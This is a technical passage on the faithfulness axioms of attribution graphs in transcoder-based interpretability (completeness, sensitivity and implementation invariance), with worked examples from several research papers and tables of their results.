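1. The vectors written before t are the token embeddings and the outputs of earlier MLP layers. With the attention patterns and denominators frozen, each vector v_k reaches t as J_k v_k, where J_k is the frozen Jacobian from its position and layer. The normalised stream that t reads is therefore the sum of all J_k v_k plus a constant vector c, which comes from any biases in the attention and normalisation layers.
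2. The preactivation is h_t = e_t · (sum over k of J_k v_k + c) + b_t.
3. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of three parts: the active features' vectors a_s d_s, the decoder bias b_dec, and the error node's vector.
4. Substituting these parts into step 2 gives one term for each embedding, feature and error node. Each term is that node's edge weight. Everything else is constant.

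The result is

h_t = (sum over s of A(s to t)) + B_t

where s runs over all earlier embeddings, features and error nodes, and B_t collects b_t, e_t · c and the decoder biases as they arrive at t. For a cross-layer feature, the edge weight already includes every layer it writes to.

To compare this with the axiom, we can use a baseline where every source is zero. The preactivation there is B_t, so the edges add up to h_t − B_t, the change in the preactivation from that baseline.

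Ameisen and colleagues give the same result in a simpler form. They use the virtual weight w(s to t) instead of the edge weight A(s to t), although a virtual weight leaves out the source's activation. They also omit B_t, consistent with their transcoder formulas, which have no biases.

The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checks the sum numerically in a toy model with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. The largest difference between a preactivation and the sum of its incoming edges was about 10⁻¹⁵, the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic.

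Suppose t has a bias B_t of −0.5 and incoming edges of 2.0, 0.7 and −0.4 from three features and 0.3 from an error node. The edges add up to 2.6, so the preactivation is 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.1. With a threshold of 1, the feature is active at 2.1.

Completeness holds here for the preactivation but not for the activation. When all sources are zero, the preactivation is −0.5, so the feature is off. The activation therefore rises by only 2.1, while the preactivation rises by 2.6, which is the sum of the edges. DeepLIFT, applied through the threshold, would multiply every edge by 2.1/2.6 so that they add up to 2.1. An attribution graph doesn't rescale the edges, so they still add up to the change in preactivation.

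### Where the biases go

B_t is constant within a graph but differs between prompts. Although the biases are fixed parameters, the decoder biases of earlier layers reach t through the frozen Jacobian, which depends on the prompt's attention patterns and normalization denominators.

Mazur and colleagues derive the constant in full for their graphs of the image generator FLUX.1. Their version includes:

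- the encoder bias of the target;
- the decoder biases of all earlier transcoders;
- the constant part of the frozen attention layers;
- the shifts that FLUX.1 and the transcoders apply at each denoising step;
- small rounding differences from recomputing the attention outputs.

They subtract this total from the preactivation and do not give it a node. Putting the decoder biases into the error nodes would also make the sum exact, but they decided against it so that an error node measures only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

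The open library *circuit-tracer* has no bias nodes either. Hanna and colleagues define its transcoders with both encoder and decoder biases, but list only input, feature, error and logit nodes. The decoder bias is part of the reconstruction, so the error node does not contain it. Under these definitions, the total of the edges into a feature should differ from its preactivation by B_t. In the example above, the difference is about a fifth of the total.

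### Conserving credit from the logit back to the prompt

A JumpReLU leaves an active feature's preactivation unchanged, so when t is active, its activation a_t equals its preactivation h_t. t's contributions to later nodes can therefore be divided among its own sources and its bias, which extends the sum from a single target to the whole graph.

Let g_t be the total effect of t on a logit per unit of activation. To calculate it, multiply the virtual weights along each path from t to the logit and add up the products. The credit of t is then a_t g_t, and

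a_t g_t = h_t g_t = (sum over s of A(s to t) g_t) + B_t g_t

Suppose t in the example has a single edge to the logit, with a virtual weight of 0.5. Its credit is 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, which divides as follows.

| Source of t | Edge into t | Credit for the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Feature 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Feature 3 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Error node | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.25 |
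| Sum | 2.1 | 1.05 |

The same step applies to each of the three features. If feature 1 has an activation of 4.0, made up of 3.6 from embeddings, 0.6 from an error node and −0.2 from its bias, its credit of 1.00 divides into 0.90, 0.15 and −0.05. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so all the credit reaches nodes without inputs after at most as many steps as the model has layers. The logit therefore equals the total credit of the embeddings, error nodes and biases.

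This is the same calculation as epsilon-LRP with the biases in the denominators. It would fail for plain GELU neurons if it used their ordinary gradient, because that gradient differs from the LRP factor f(z)/z. It fails in a different way when units multiply each other, because it can then count the same credit twice.

Conservation along paths also assumes fixed gates, meaning that every active feature stays active and every inactive one stays inactive. This is always true on the original prompt. *One Nonlinearity Left* tests what happens when it isn't, by reversing the sign of one layer-1 feature in the toy model and comparing the resulting changes in later preactivations with the graph's predictions. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was 0.997 after one layer, 0.796 after two and 0.483 after six. About 20 of the 96 features in each layer had crossed their thresholds.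 Freezing the denominators as well barely improved the predictions from the second layer on, so the gates caused most of the error. The model is too small and artificial for these figures to apply to a real transformer.

### Inactive targets and frozen attention

Suppose a feature receives edges of 2.0 and −3.0 and has no bias. Its preactivation is −1.0, so it is off and sends no credit onward. Conservation applies only to the credit of active features. The edges still add up to the preactivation, and Mazur and colleagues give this as one reason to decompose preactivations instead of activations. But a standard attribution graph has no node for an inactive feature, so it does not show that the −3.0 edge kept the feature off.

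Frozen attention is a separate limitation, because the incoming edges can add up exactly and still omit the step a reader most wants explained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three lettered options was the year the Second World War ended, and traced its answer, "B". The graph attributes the answer mostly to the "B" token beside the correct option. It doesn't explain how the model recognised that option as correct, because it assigns no credit for setting the frozen attention weights.

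*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies a similar decomposition to attention. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax that turns scores into weights, depends on the product of the residual streams at those positions. Writing each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error splits the score into contributions from pairs of terms, one from each position. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but not to the attention weight, which also depends on the head's scores for other positions.

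Including the bias in these sums can be informative. On the multiple-choice prompt, the bias at the attending position interacted with "correct answer" features at the options. Kamath and colleagues infer that the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and that this tendency becomes stronger when the prompt asks for one.

### How much credit thresholds and pruning remove

In exact arithmetic, a feature's incoming edges in the full graph add up to its activity. Researchers work with smaller graphs, and each omitted edge changes the sum. In the earlier example, dropping the edge of 0.7 lowers the total from 2.6 to 1.9, while dropping the edge of −0.4 instead raises it to 3.0.

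Mazur and colleagues measured this effect on 86 target features, 51 in FLUX.1's image stream and 35 in its text stream. They calculated the difference between the edge sum and h_t − B_t as a percentage of h_t − B_t.

| Stage | Image targets, mean error | Text targets, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| After pruning | 12.4% | 9.1% |

The error before pruning comes almost entirely from a rule that discards any edge with a weight below 0.001. Each such edge contributes little, but an image target has thousands of them. Low-precision arithmetic added at most 0.35 percentage points in the four cases that Mazur and colleagues recomputed at higher precision. The error varies widely between targets, and for some it was close to 30% even before pruning. Targets with a small h_t − B_t tend to have the largest percentage errors, because the same omission is a larger share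 of the total.

Their pruning step keeps the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the target, and then the edges responsible for 98% of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues use the same thresholds for language models, and the software of Hanna and colleagues uses them by default. In language-model graphs, this pruning typically cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

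Another way to simplify a graph is to merge all copies of a feature at different positions into one node and add their edge weights, as Mazur and colleagues do. This preserves the sum, but a feature that contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another will appear to contribute nothing.

### Credit that ends in error nodes

Conservation guarantees that all the credit is assigned, but it may be assigned to a node that nobody can interpret. Mazur and colleagues calculated how the pruned graphs divide h_t − B_t among each target's sources, averaged over targets.

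| Destination | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Input embeddings | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to the edge threshold | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Lost to pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The graphs attribute most of the preactivation to features for text targets, but less than half for image targets. Not all of the 30.1% assigned to error nodes comes from transcoder error, because these nodes also include features whose incoming edges the software did not compute. It computes incoming edges for at most 1,000 nodes per graph and pools the remaining features. The 0.7% for text targets is smaller than the 5.1% in the earlier table because these shares are signed, so positive and negative omissions partly cancel in the average.

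Error nodes can dominate a language model's attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The incoming edges still add up exactly to each feature's activity, but the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens are error nodes.

In a joint report published on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations list this among the method's main limitations. They write that in many cases error nodes prevented them from tracing the important circuits. Better reconstruction does not necessarily solve the problem. On GPT-2, they gave each per-layer transcoder a linear connection that bypasses its sparse features. This reduced the reconstruction error, but the graphs generally did not trace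 more of the output back to the prompt. They suspect that the extra connection carries errors forward from earlier layers.

### Influence scores and the three meanings of completeness

To decide which nodes to prune, Ameisen and colleagues use the absolute value of every edge instead of the signed credit described above. They divide the absolute values of the edges into each target by their total, so that the inputs always add up to 1. In the running example, that total is 3.4.

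| Source of t | Edge | Signed share of 2.6 | Share in the influence calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 77% | 59% |
| Feature 2 | 0.7 | 27% | 21% |
| Feature 3 | −0.4 | −15% | 12% |
| Error node | 0.3 | 12% | 9% |

Feature 3 lowers t's preactivation but receives a positive share, and the bias receives nothing. The shares add up to 1 by construction, whether or not the edges account for the preactivation. If two sources contribute 100 and −99, each gets about half of the influence, although together they contribute only 1.

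If N is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over all paths is N + N² + N³ + …. The series is finite because the graph has no loops. Influence measures importance rather than dividing up the logit's value, but it is still useful. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.

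They derive two scores from these shares. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the logit from embeddings through features alone. The graph completeness score is the average share of each target's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the target's influence. Suppose a logit gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and that the feature gets 80% from embeddings and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The graph completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 1.9, or about 0.85.

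For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph completeness score was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. Longer paths in the per-layer graph probably explain much of this gap. If a fifth of the influence goes to error nodes at every step, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four.

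Pruning lowers the graph completeness score because the calculation counts removed nodes as errors. For another prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented security group, Ameisen and colleagues report these values:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph can satisfy the completeness axiom and still have a low graph completeness score, because edges from error nodes count towards the sum of incoming edges but not towards the score.

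Researchers also use the word for a test of circuits, the small parts of a model that they believe produce a behaviour. The post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* lists completeness beside faithfulness and minimality as one of the existing metrics. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the researcher disables the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour the rest of the model still produces:

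circuit completeness = (m(model without the circuit) − m(everything disabled)) / (m(whole model) − m(everything disabled))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0.4 without the circuit and 0 with everything disabled, the circuit completeness is 0.1. The ideal is 0, because removing a circuit that contains every relevant part leaves nothing that could produce the behaviour. The ideal graph completeness score, by contrast, is 1.

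## Sensitivity: whether everything that matters receives credit

The edges into a feature can add up exactly even when something that influenced the output has no edge. Two axioms, which Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity (a) and sensitivity (b), test whether credit goes to the right variables. As before, R_i is the attribution of variable i, x is the input and x⁰ is the baseline.

- Sensitivity (a): if x and x⁰ differ only in variable i, and F(x) ≠ F(x⁰), then R_i ≠ 0.
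- Sensitivity (b): if F does not depend on variable i, then R_i = 0 for every input and baseline.

Axiom (b) also has the name "dummy", from economic research on how to divide the cost of a shared project.

Completeness implies (a) if every unchanged variable gets zero. When only variable i changes, R_i must then equal the whole change in F, which is not zero. Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication without this condition, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the condition is necessary. Integrated gradients always meet it because the formula multiplies by x_i − x⁰_i, and DeepLIFT has the same factor.

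A method without this factor can be complete and still fail (a). Let F = x_1 x_2, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), so that only x_1 differs and F rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a method integrates the gradient along a path that lowers x_2 to 0, raises x_1 to 1, and then raises x_2 back to 1. F changes only in the last step, so x_2 gets all the credit and x_1 gets none.

### Which classical methods fail

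Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate a failure of (a) with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at the input, x = 2, is zero.

- Gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0.
- Integrated gradients average a gradient that is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.
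- DeepLIFT also gives 1. The ReLU's preactivation falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5, and the two weights of −1 cancel.
- Epsilon-LRP gives 0. The hidden unit's activation is zero, so it receives no relevance to pass on to x.

Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so both methods must have this problem here, although Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP avoids it.

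Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2), which exposes a gap in axiom (a). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it remains 1 if either input alone is set to zero, so both the gradient and the effect of removing one input are zero. Axiom (a) allows a method to give both inputs zero credit here, because it applies only when changing a single variable changes the output. But completeness with a baseline of (0, 0) requires the attributions to sum to 1, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign 0.5 to each input.

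Axiom (b) holds for gradient times input and integrated gradients, since a function that ignores a variable has a zero gradient with respect to it everywhere. DeepLIFT can violate it. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always have the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The network f − g + x_3 therefore always returns x_3, so x_1 and x_2 should get no credit. At (3, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to x_1 and x_2 through f, and 2 and −1 through g. Subtracting these leaves x_1 with −0.5 and x_2 with 0.5, although neither affects the output. These credits sum to zero, so a completeness check would not detect the error.

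| Method | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | fails where the function is flat at the input | holds |
| Epsilon-LRP on ReLU networks, biases in the denominators | fails in the same cases | holds |
| DeepLIFT | holds if every nonlinear function acts on one number at a time | can fail |
| Integrated gradients | holds if F is continuous | holds |

### Inactive features as missing nodes

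An edge weight is gradient times input, but saturation is not a problem for a single edge because a target's preactivation is a linear function of its sources. If setting a source to zero changes the preactivation, the change is equal to the edge weight, so the weight is not zero. Edges into an active feature therefore satisfy (a) for its preactivation.

The graph as a whole can still fail (a) for the output. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) can be written as a replacement model with one feature, which has an encoder weight of −1, a bias of 1 and a threshold of 0. The feature contributes −1 times its activation to a logit with a bias of 1.

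| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature's preactivation, 1 − x | 0.5 | −1 |
| Feature's activation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit of x for the logit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Combined credit of the biases | 0 | 1 |

At x = 2 the feature is inactive, so it is not a node in the graph. This leaves x without a path to the logit, and the bias receives all the credit, even though setting x to zero would lower the logit from 1 to 0. The credit of x grows as x suppresses the feature, then drops to zero once the feature is completely off.

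The standard graph omits the edge from x to the inactive feature because it omits the feature itself, not because the edge formula fails. The formula gives this edge a value of 2 × (−1) = −2, which added to the bias of 1 equals the feature's preactivation of −1.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same situation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, and other features that activate for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what turned the "can't answer" features off, but a standard graph of the prompt does not contain those features. Lindsey and colleagues list how to find important suppressive edges as an open question about attribution graphs.

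A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph as a target. Without such a suspicion, there are tens of millions of candidates, but a second prompt on which the missing features are active can narrow the search. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that would turn on if a single other feature were ablated. The edges are enough to test this for direct effects in the local replacement model. In the earlier example of an inactive feature with edges of 2.0 and −3.0, removing the source of the −3.0 edge would raise the preactivation to 2.0, enough to pass a threshold of 1.

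The test misses features that several sources suppress at once. In the two-input example from Shrikumar and colleagues, removing either input raises the hidden unit's preactivation only from −1 to 0, so the unit stays off.

Combining many prompts does not solve the problem either. Ameisen and colleagues weight each connection by how often its two features are active together, to filter out connections that never matter in practice. This weighting also filters out connections through which one feature consistently keeps the other off.

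### Credit lost through frozen attention

A token can also lose credit when it affects the output through attention patterns, because the local replacement model treats those patterns as constants. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" gets almost no credit in their acronym prompt.

For example, suppose a head at the last token attends to two earlier tokens. Full attention to token 1 adds 1 to a logit, and attention to token 2 adds nothing. The head's attention score is 4z for token 1, where z is the activation of a feature on that token, and 0 for token 2. The OV matrix maps the feature to zero. With z = 1, the attention weight on token 1 is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.98, so the head adds 0.98 to the logit. With z = 0, each token gets half the attention and the head adds 0.5. The feature therefore raises the logit by 0.48, but its edge to the logit is zero.

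This violates (a) for the original model but not for the local replacement model. In the replacement model, the attention weight stays at 0.98 for any value of z, so the logit does not depend on z and an edge of zero is correct. Whether the edges satisfy the axiom depends on the function, and the graph uses one in which no token can change the attention weights.

Interventions may not reveal the omission. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so suppressing z would appear to have no effect.

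The loss from freezing attention may be modest on average. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced a model's whole internal state at one point with its state from another prompt, and freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect. But the loss can still be large on particular prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. One is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token but does not show that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt".

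Graphs built from MLP neurons can have the same limitation. The tracing method in *ADAG* (2026), for example, stops gradients through the parts of attention that determine the pattern.

Letting those gradients through would recover only part of the credit. In the example, the attention weight is nearly saturated at 0.98, so its derivative with respect to the score is only 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Gradient times activation therefore gives z a credit of about 0.07, roughly a seventh of its actual effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that attribution patching underestimated many important queries and keys (the vectors whose dot product gives an attention score) in the model Pythia-12B, and that saturated attention was a likely cause. Its correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the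 model. This would give z its full 0.48. For all the queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Exact recomputation can still miss redundant tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a head that divides its attention between two positions with identical values. If only one score drops, attention moves to the other position and the output stays the same. The output changes only when both scores drop. As in the two-input saturation example, axiom (a) does not require either score to receive credit.

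### What query-key attributions restore

The decomposition of attention scores by Kamath and colleagues, mentioned earlier, restores some of the missing credit. A head's score for attending from position q to position k is

S(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, and W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. Some models also divide the score by a constant. With each stream written as feature vectors a_i d_i plus a bias and an error, the score becomes

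S(q, k) = sum over i and j of a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error

A feature with activation 2 at query position q and a feature with activation 3 at key position k together contribute 6 times their pair weight, the number in parentheses. The pair weight does not depend on the prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same sum and uses these weights to describe which features can attract attention from which others.

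On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the decomposition restores credit to "Aunt" in two steps. First, some heads at the "Sally" token attend to "Aunt" and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. They do this because first-name features on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally", because they attend to names in general and especially to the names of aunts and uncles.

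Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where the relevant heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

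In another case, two prompts differed mainly in which attention heads carried the edges. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer receive strong inputs from the "banana" token, and the source features do not clearly explain the different answers. The decomposition shows that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group when it does not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side inputs of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

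One limitation of the method is that it explains attention scores, not attention weights, which depend only on the differences between scores. If we ignore normalisation and position effects, the interaction between a query-side feature and the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so it does not change the attention weights. The interaction still gets credit, which violates (b) if the decomposition is read as an explanation of the attention pattern.

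The number of pairs is another difficulty. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a few interpretable subspaces, using the fact that the rank of W_QK is much lower than the dimension of the residual stream. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of heads to examine by training the model further until its attention is sparse. On a task about opposites, a small set of heads then carried the relevant information, and features for "large" and "opposite" explained where those heads attended.

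Kamath and colleagues also had to change the graph to find out which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge spans, so they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to limit each edge to one layer. Several heads in that layer can still carry the same edge, but no edge passes through a chain of heads. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the graph loses the exact sum of edges that transcoders provide.

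### Credit for variables that do not matter

In the local replacement model, edges satisfy (b). If a target's preactivation does not depend directly on a source, the virtual weight is zero, and so is the edge. The influence scores used for pruning can violate (b). Suppose a source feeds two features that have identical encoders and exactly opposite effects on a logit. The source never changes the logit, but it gets a positive influence score because the calculation uses absolute values.

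The axiom can also fail because the transcoder has dependences that the original model lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. Its first output is |x_1|, which does not depend on x_2 or x_3. In one experiment, about 5% of the training data consisted of a single repeated point, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. Training penalised active features, so the transcoder learned one feature for the whole point, which incurred a smaller penalty than three separate features.

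In a simplified version, the feature computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. At the repeated point, its activation is 3 − 2 = 1, which is the correct value for all three outputs. The credit for the first output is as follows.

| Source | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 |
| x_3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias | 0 | −2 |
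| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The transcoder's output is exact here, so the error node is zero and does not indicate a problem. But if x_2 falls to 0, the feature turns off and stops contributing to the first output, while the original network's first output stays at 1.

Olah proposes to fix this by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's during training. This removed the memorised feature in the toy model. He describes the work as preliminary and does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons that represent several features at once blur the Jacobian.

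The replacement model can also lack a dependence that the original has. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The original network's answer depends on the first layer's results, but a graph built from this transcoder would have no edges for that step, so it would fail (a) for the original model.

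In their LessWrong post, the researchers attribute the shortcut to the training penalty, because an active feature can write to later layers with almost no increase in that penalty. They also report indirect evidence from real models. In graphs for Gemma 2, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the top logit with a cross-layer transcoder, while all layers contributed comparably with per-layer transcoders. The true circuits in Gemma 2 are unknown, so this comparison cannot establish how many real steps the cross-layer graphs skipped.

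## Implementation invariance: whether equivalent networks receive the same edges

Two networks F and G are functionally equivalent if F(x) = G(x) for every input x, even if their weights and layers differ. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give each variable the same R_i under F as under G whenever the two are equivalent, for every input and baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues derive the axiom from the definition of attribution as dividing credit for the output among the inputs, which does not involve the units in between. They also note that a network can have more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs may reach different weights but the same function. If a method violates the axiom, its explanation of a prediction may depend on the random initialization.

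The axiom does not transfer directly to attribution graphs, because an edge joins two internal units and an equivalent network may contain neither of them. But a researcher can rescale or duplicate the features of a replacement model, freeze different parts of the original model, or train a second dictionary, and check whether the edges change.

### Derivatives and finite differences

A derivative depends only on the function's values near a point, so equivalent networks have the same gradients. Backpropagation computes them with the chain rule. If h is an intermediate quantity between g and f, then

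∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂g

The left side does not contain h, so the result is the same whichever intermediate quantity is used. Because gradient times input and integrated gradients use only gradients of the whole function, they satisfy the axiom.

DeepLIFT multiplies finite differences instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues write that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general. It does hold with a single intermediate quantity h, because the change in h cancels from the product, but it fails when a unit combines several inputs. DeepLIFT applies one multiplier to everything that enters a ReLU, so how it divides credit depends on which terms the network adds before the ReLU and which it adds afterwards.

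The two equivalent networks from the discussion of sensitivity (b) differ in exactly this way:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, both return 1. The attributions of x_1 and x_2 are:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
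| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Epsilon-LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Epsilon-LRP, biases in the denominators | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair to show that both DeepLIFT and LRP violate the axiom. The LRP violation occurs only if the denominators omit the biases. With the biases included, epsilon-LRP matches gradient times input and is invariant on every ReLU network.

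Some other LRP rules violate the axiom even when the rewritten part of the network is linear. The z⁺ rule, for instance, passes relevance only to units that contribute positively. Let y = x_1, with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 9, so y does not depend on x_2. An equivalent network copies x_2 into two hidden units, p and n, and computes y = x_1 + p − n. The positive contributions are now 1 from x_1 and 9 from p, so the z⁺ rule gives x_1 a relevance of 0.1 and x_2 a relevance of 0.9. The gradient with respect to x_2 is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as in the original network.

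*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows the same failure in an image classifier whose output does not depend on certain regions of the image. Two neurons in an added linear layer sum the activations of those regions with opposite signs, and the next layer cancels them. The classifier still computes the same function, but the z⁺ rule now assigns most of the relevance to the regions that don't affect the output.

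### The order of multiplication

Transformers also multiply activations together, and the LRP rules for these products violate implementation invariance too. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. apply this rule to y = x_1 x_2 x_3 at (2, 3, 4), where y = 24.

If the network computes (x_1 x_2) x_3, the last multiplication gives 12 to x_3 and 12 to the product x_1 x_2, and the product's 12 is then split into 6 for x_1 and 6 for x_2. If it computes x_1 (x_2 x_3), x_1 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The credits of x_1 and x_3 therefore depend on where the brackets are.

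| Method | (x_1 x_2) x_3 | x_1 (x_2 x_3) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

Leave-one-out is the change in the output when one input goes to zero. It satisfies the axiom because its definition refers only to outputs.

You et al. then tested the same effect in attention. Without the softmax, an attention layer computes the product of its query matrix Q, transposed key matrix Kᵀ and value matrix V, which a network can evaluate as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). They built one small network of each kind, with shared weights so that both computed the same function, and trained them to classify handwritten digits in 14 × 14 pixel MNIST images, reaching 85% accuracy. For each attribution method, they correlated the two networks' pixel attributions with each other and with leave-one-out scores.

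| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, one network | With leave-one-out, the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP violates the axiom in practice as well as in the three-number example. Integrated gradients satisfy it but tend to rank pixels in the opposite order to leave-one-out. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

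Their results on BERT make even the first half of that conclusion debatable. On short film reviews, the average correlation with leave-one-out was −0.05 for integrated gradients, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the figures were 0.00, 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients, the only one of the three guaranteed to be invariant, did worst both times. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, since it assigns no importance to redundant inputs, but these correlations offer little support for choosing a method by this axiom alone. The bracket experiment also doesn't extend directly to standard transformers, where a softmax between the two products makes regrouping impossible.

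One solution is to convert equivalent networks to a standard form before computing attributions. Batch normalisation, a layer common in image networks, applies a fixed scale and shift after training. LRP can give different results depending on whether the scale and shift are a separate layer or part of the preceding convolution, so researchers merge the two first. You et al. suggest similarly treating larger attention blocks as single units, but leave this to future work. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which can't be merged in the same way because its denominator changes with the input.

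Attribution graphs avoid the problem because they freeze their denominators. Dividing by a constant is linear, so an edge has the same weight whether the software divides the vector before or after taking its dot product with the target's encoder.

### Rescaling and splitting features

Edges between features share one kind of invariance with gradients. The edge weight a_s (e_t · J d_s) depends on the frozen Jacobian J, but not on how the model factors it. For example, an attention head stores its OV matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between these two factors changes both of them but leaves the OV matrix, and hence every edge, unchanged.

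Rewriting the features themselves can change the edges. In the earlier example, the source has an activation of 4 and the virtual weight is 0.7. The target has a preactivation of 3.0 and a threshold of 1, and its virtual weight to a logit is 0.5. Each rewriting below leaves the transcoder's function unchanged.

| Rewriting | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
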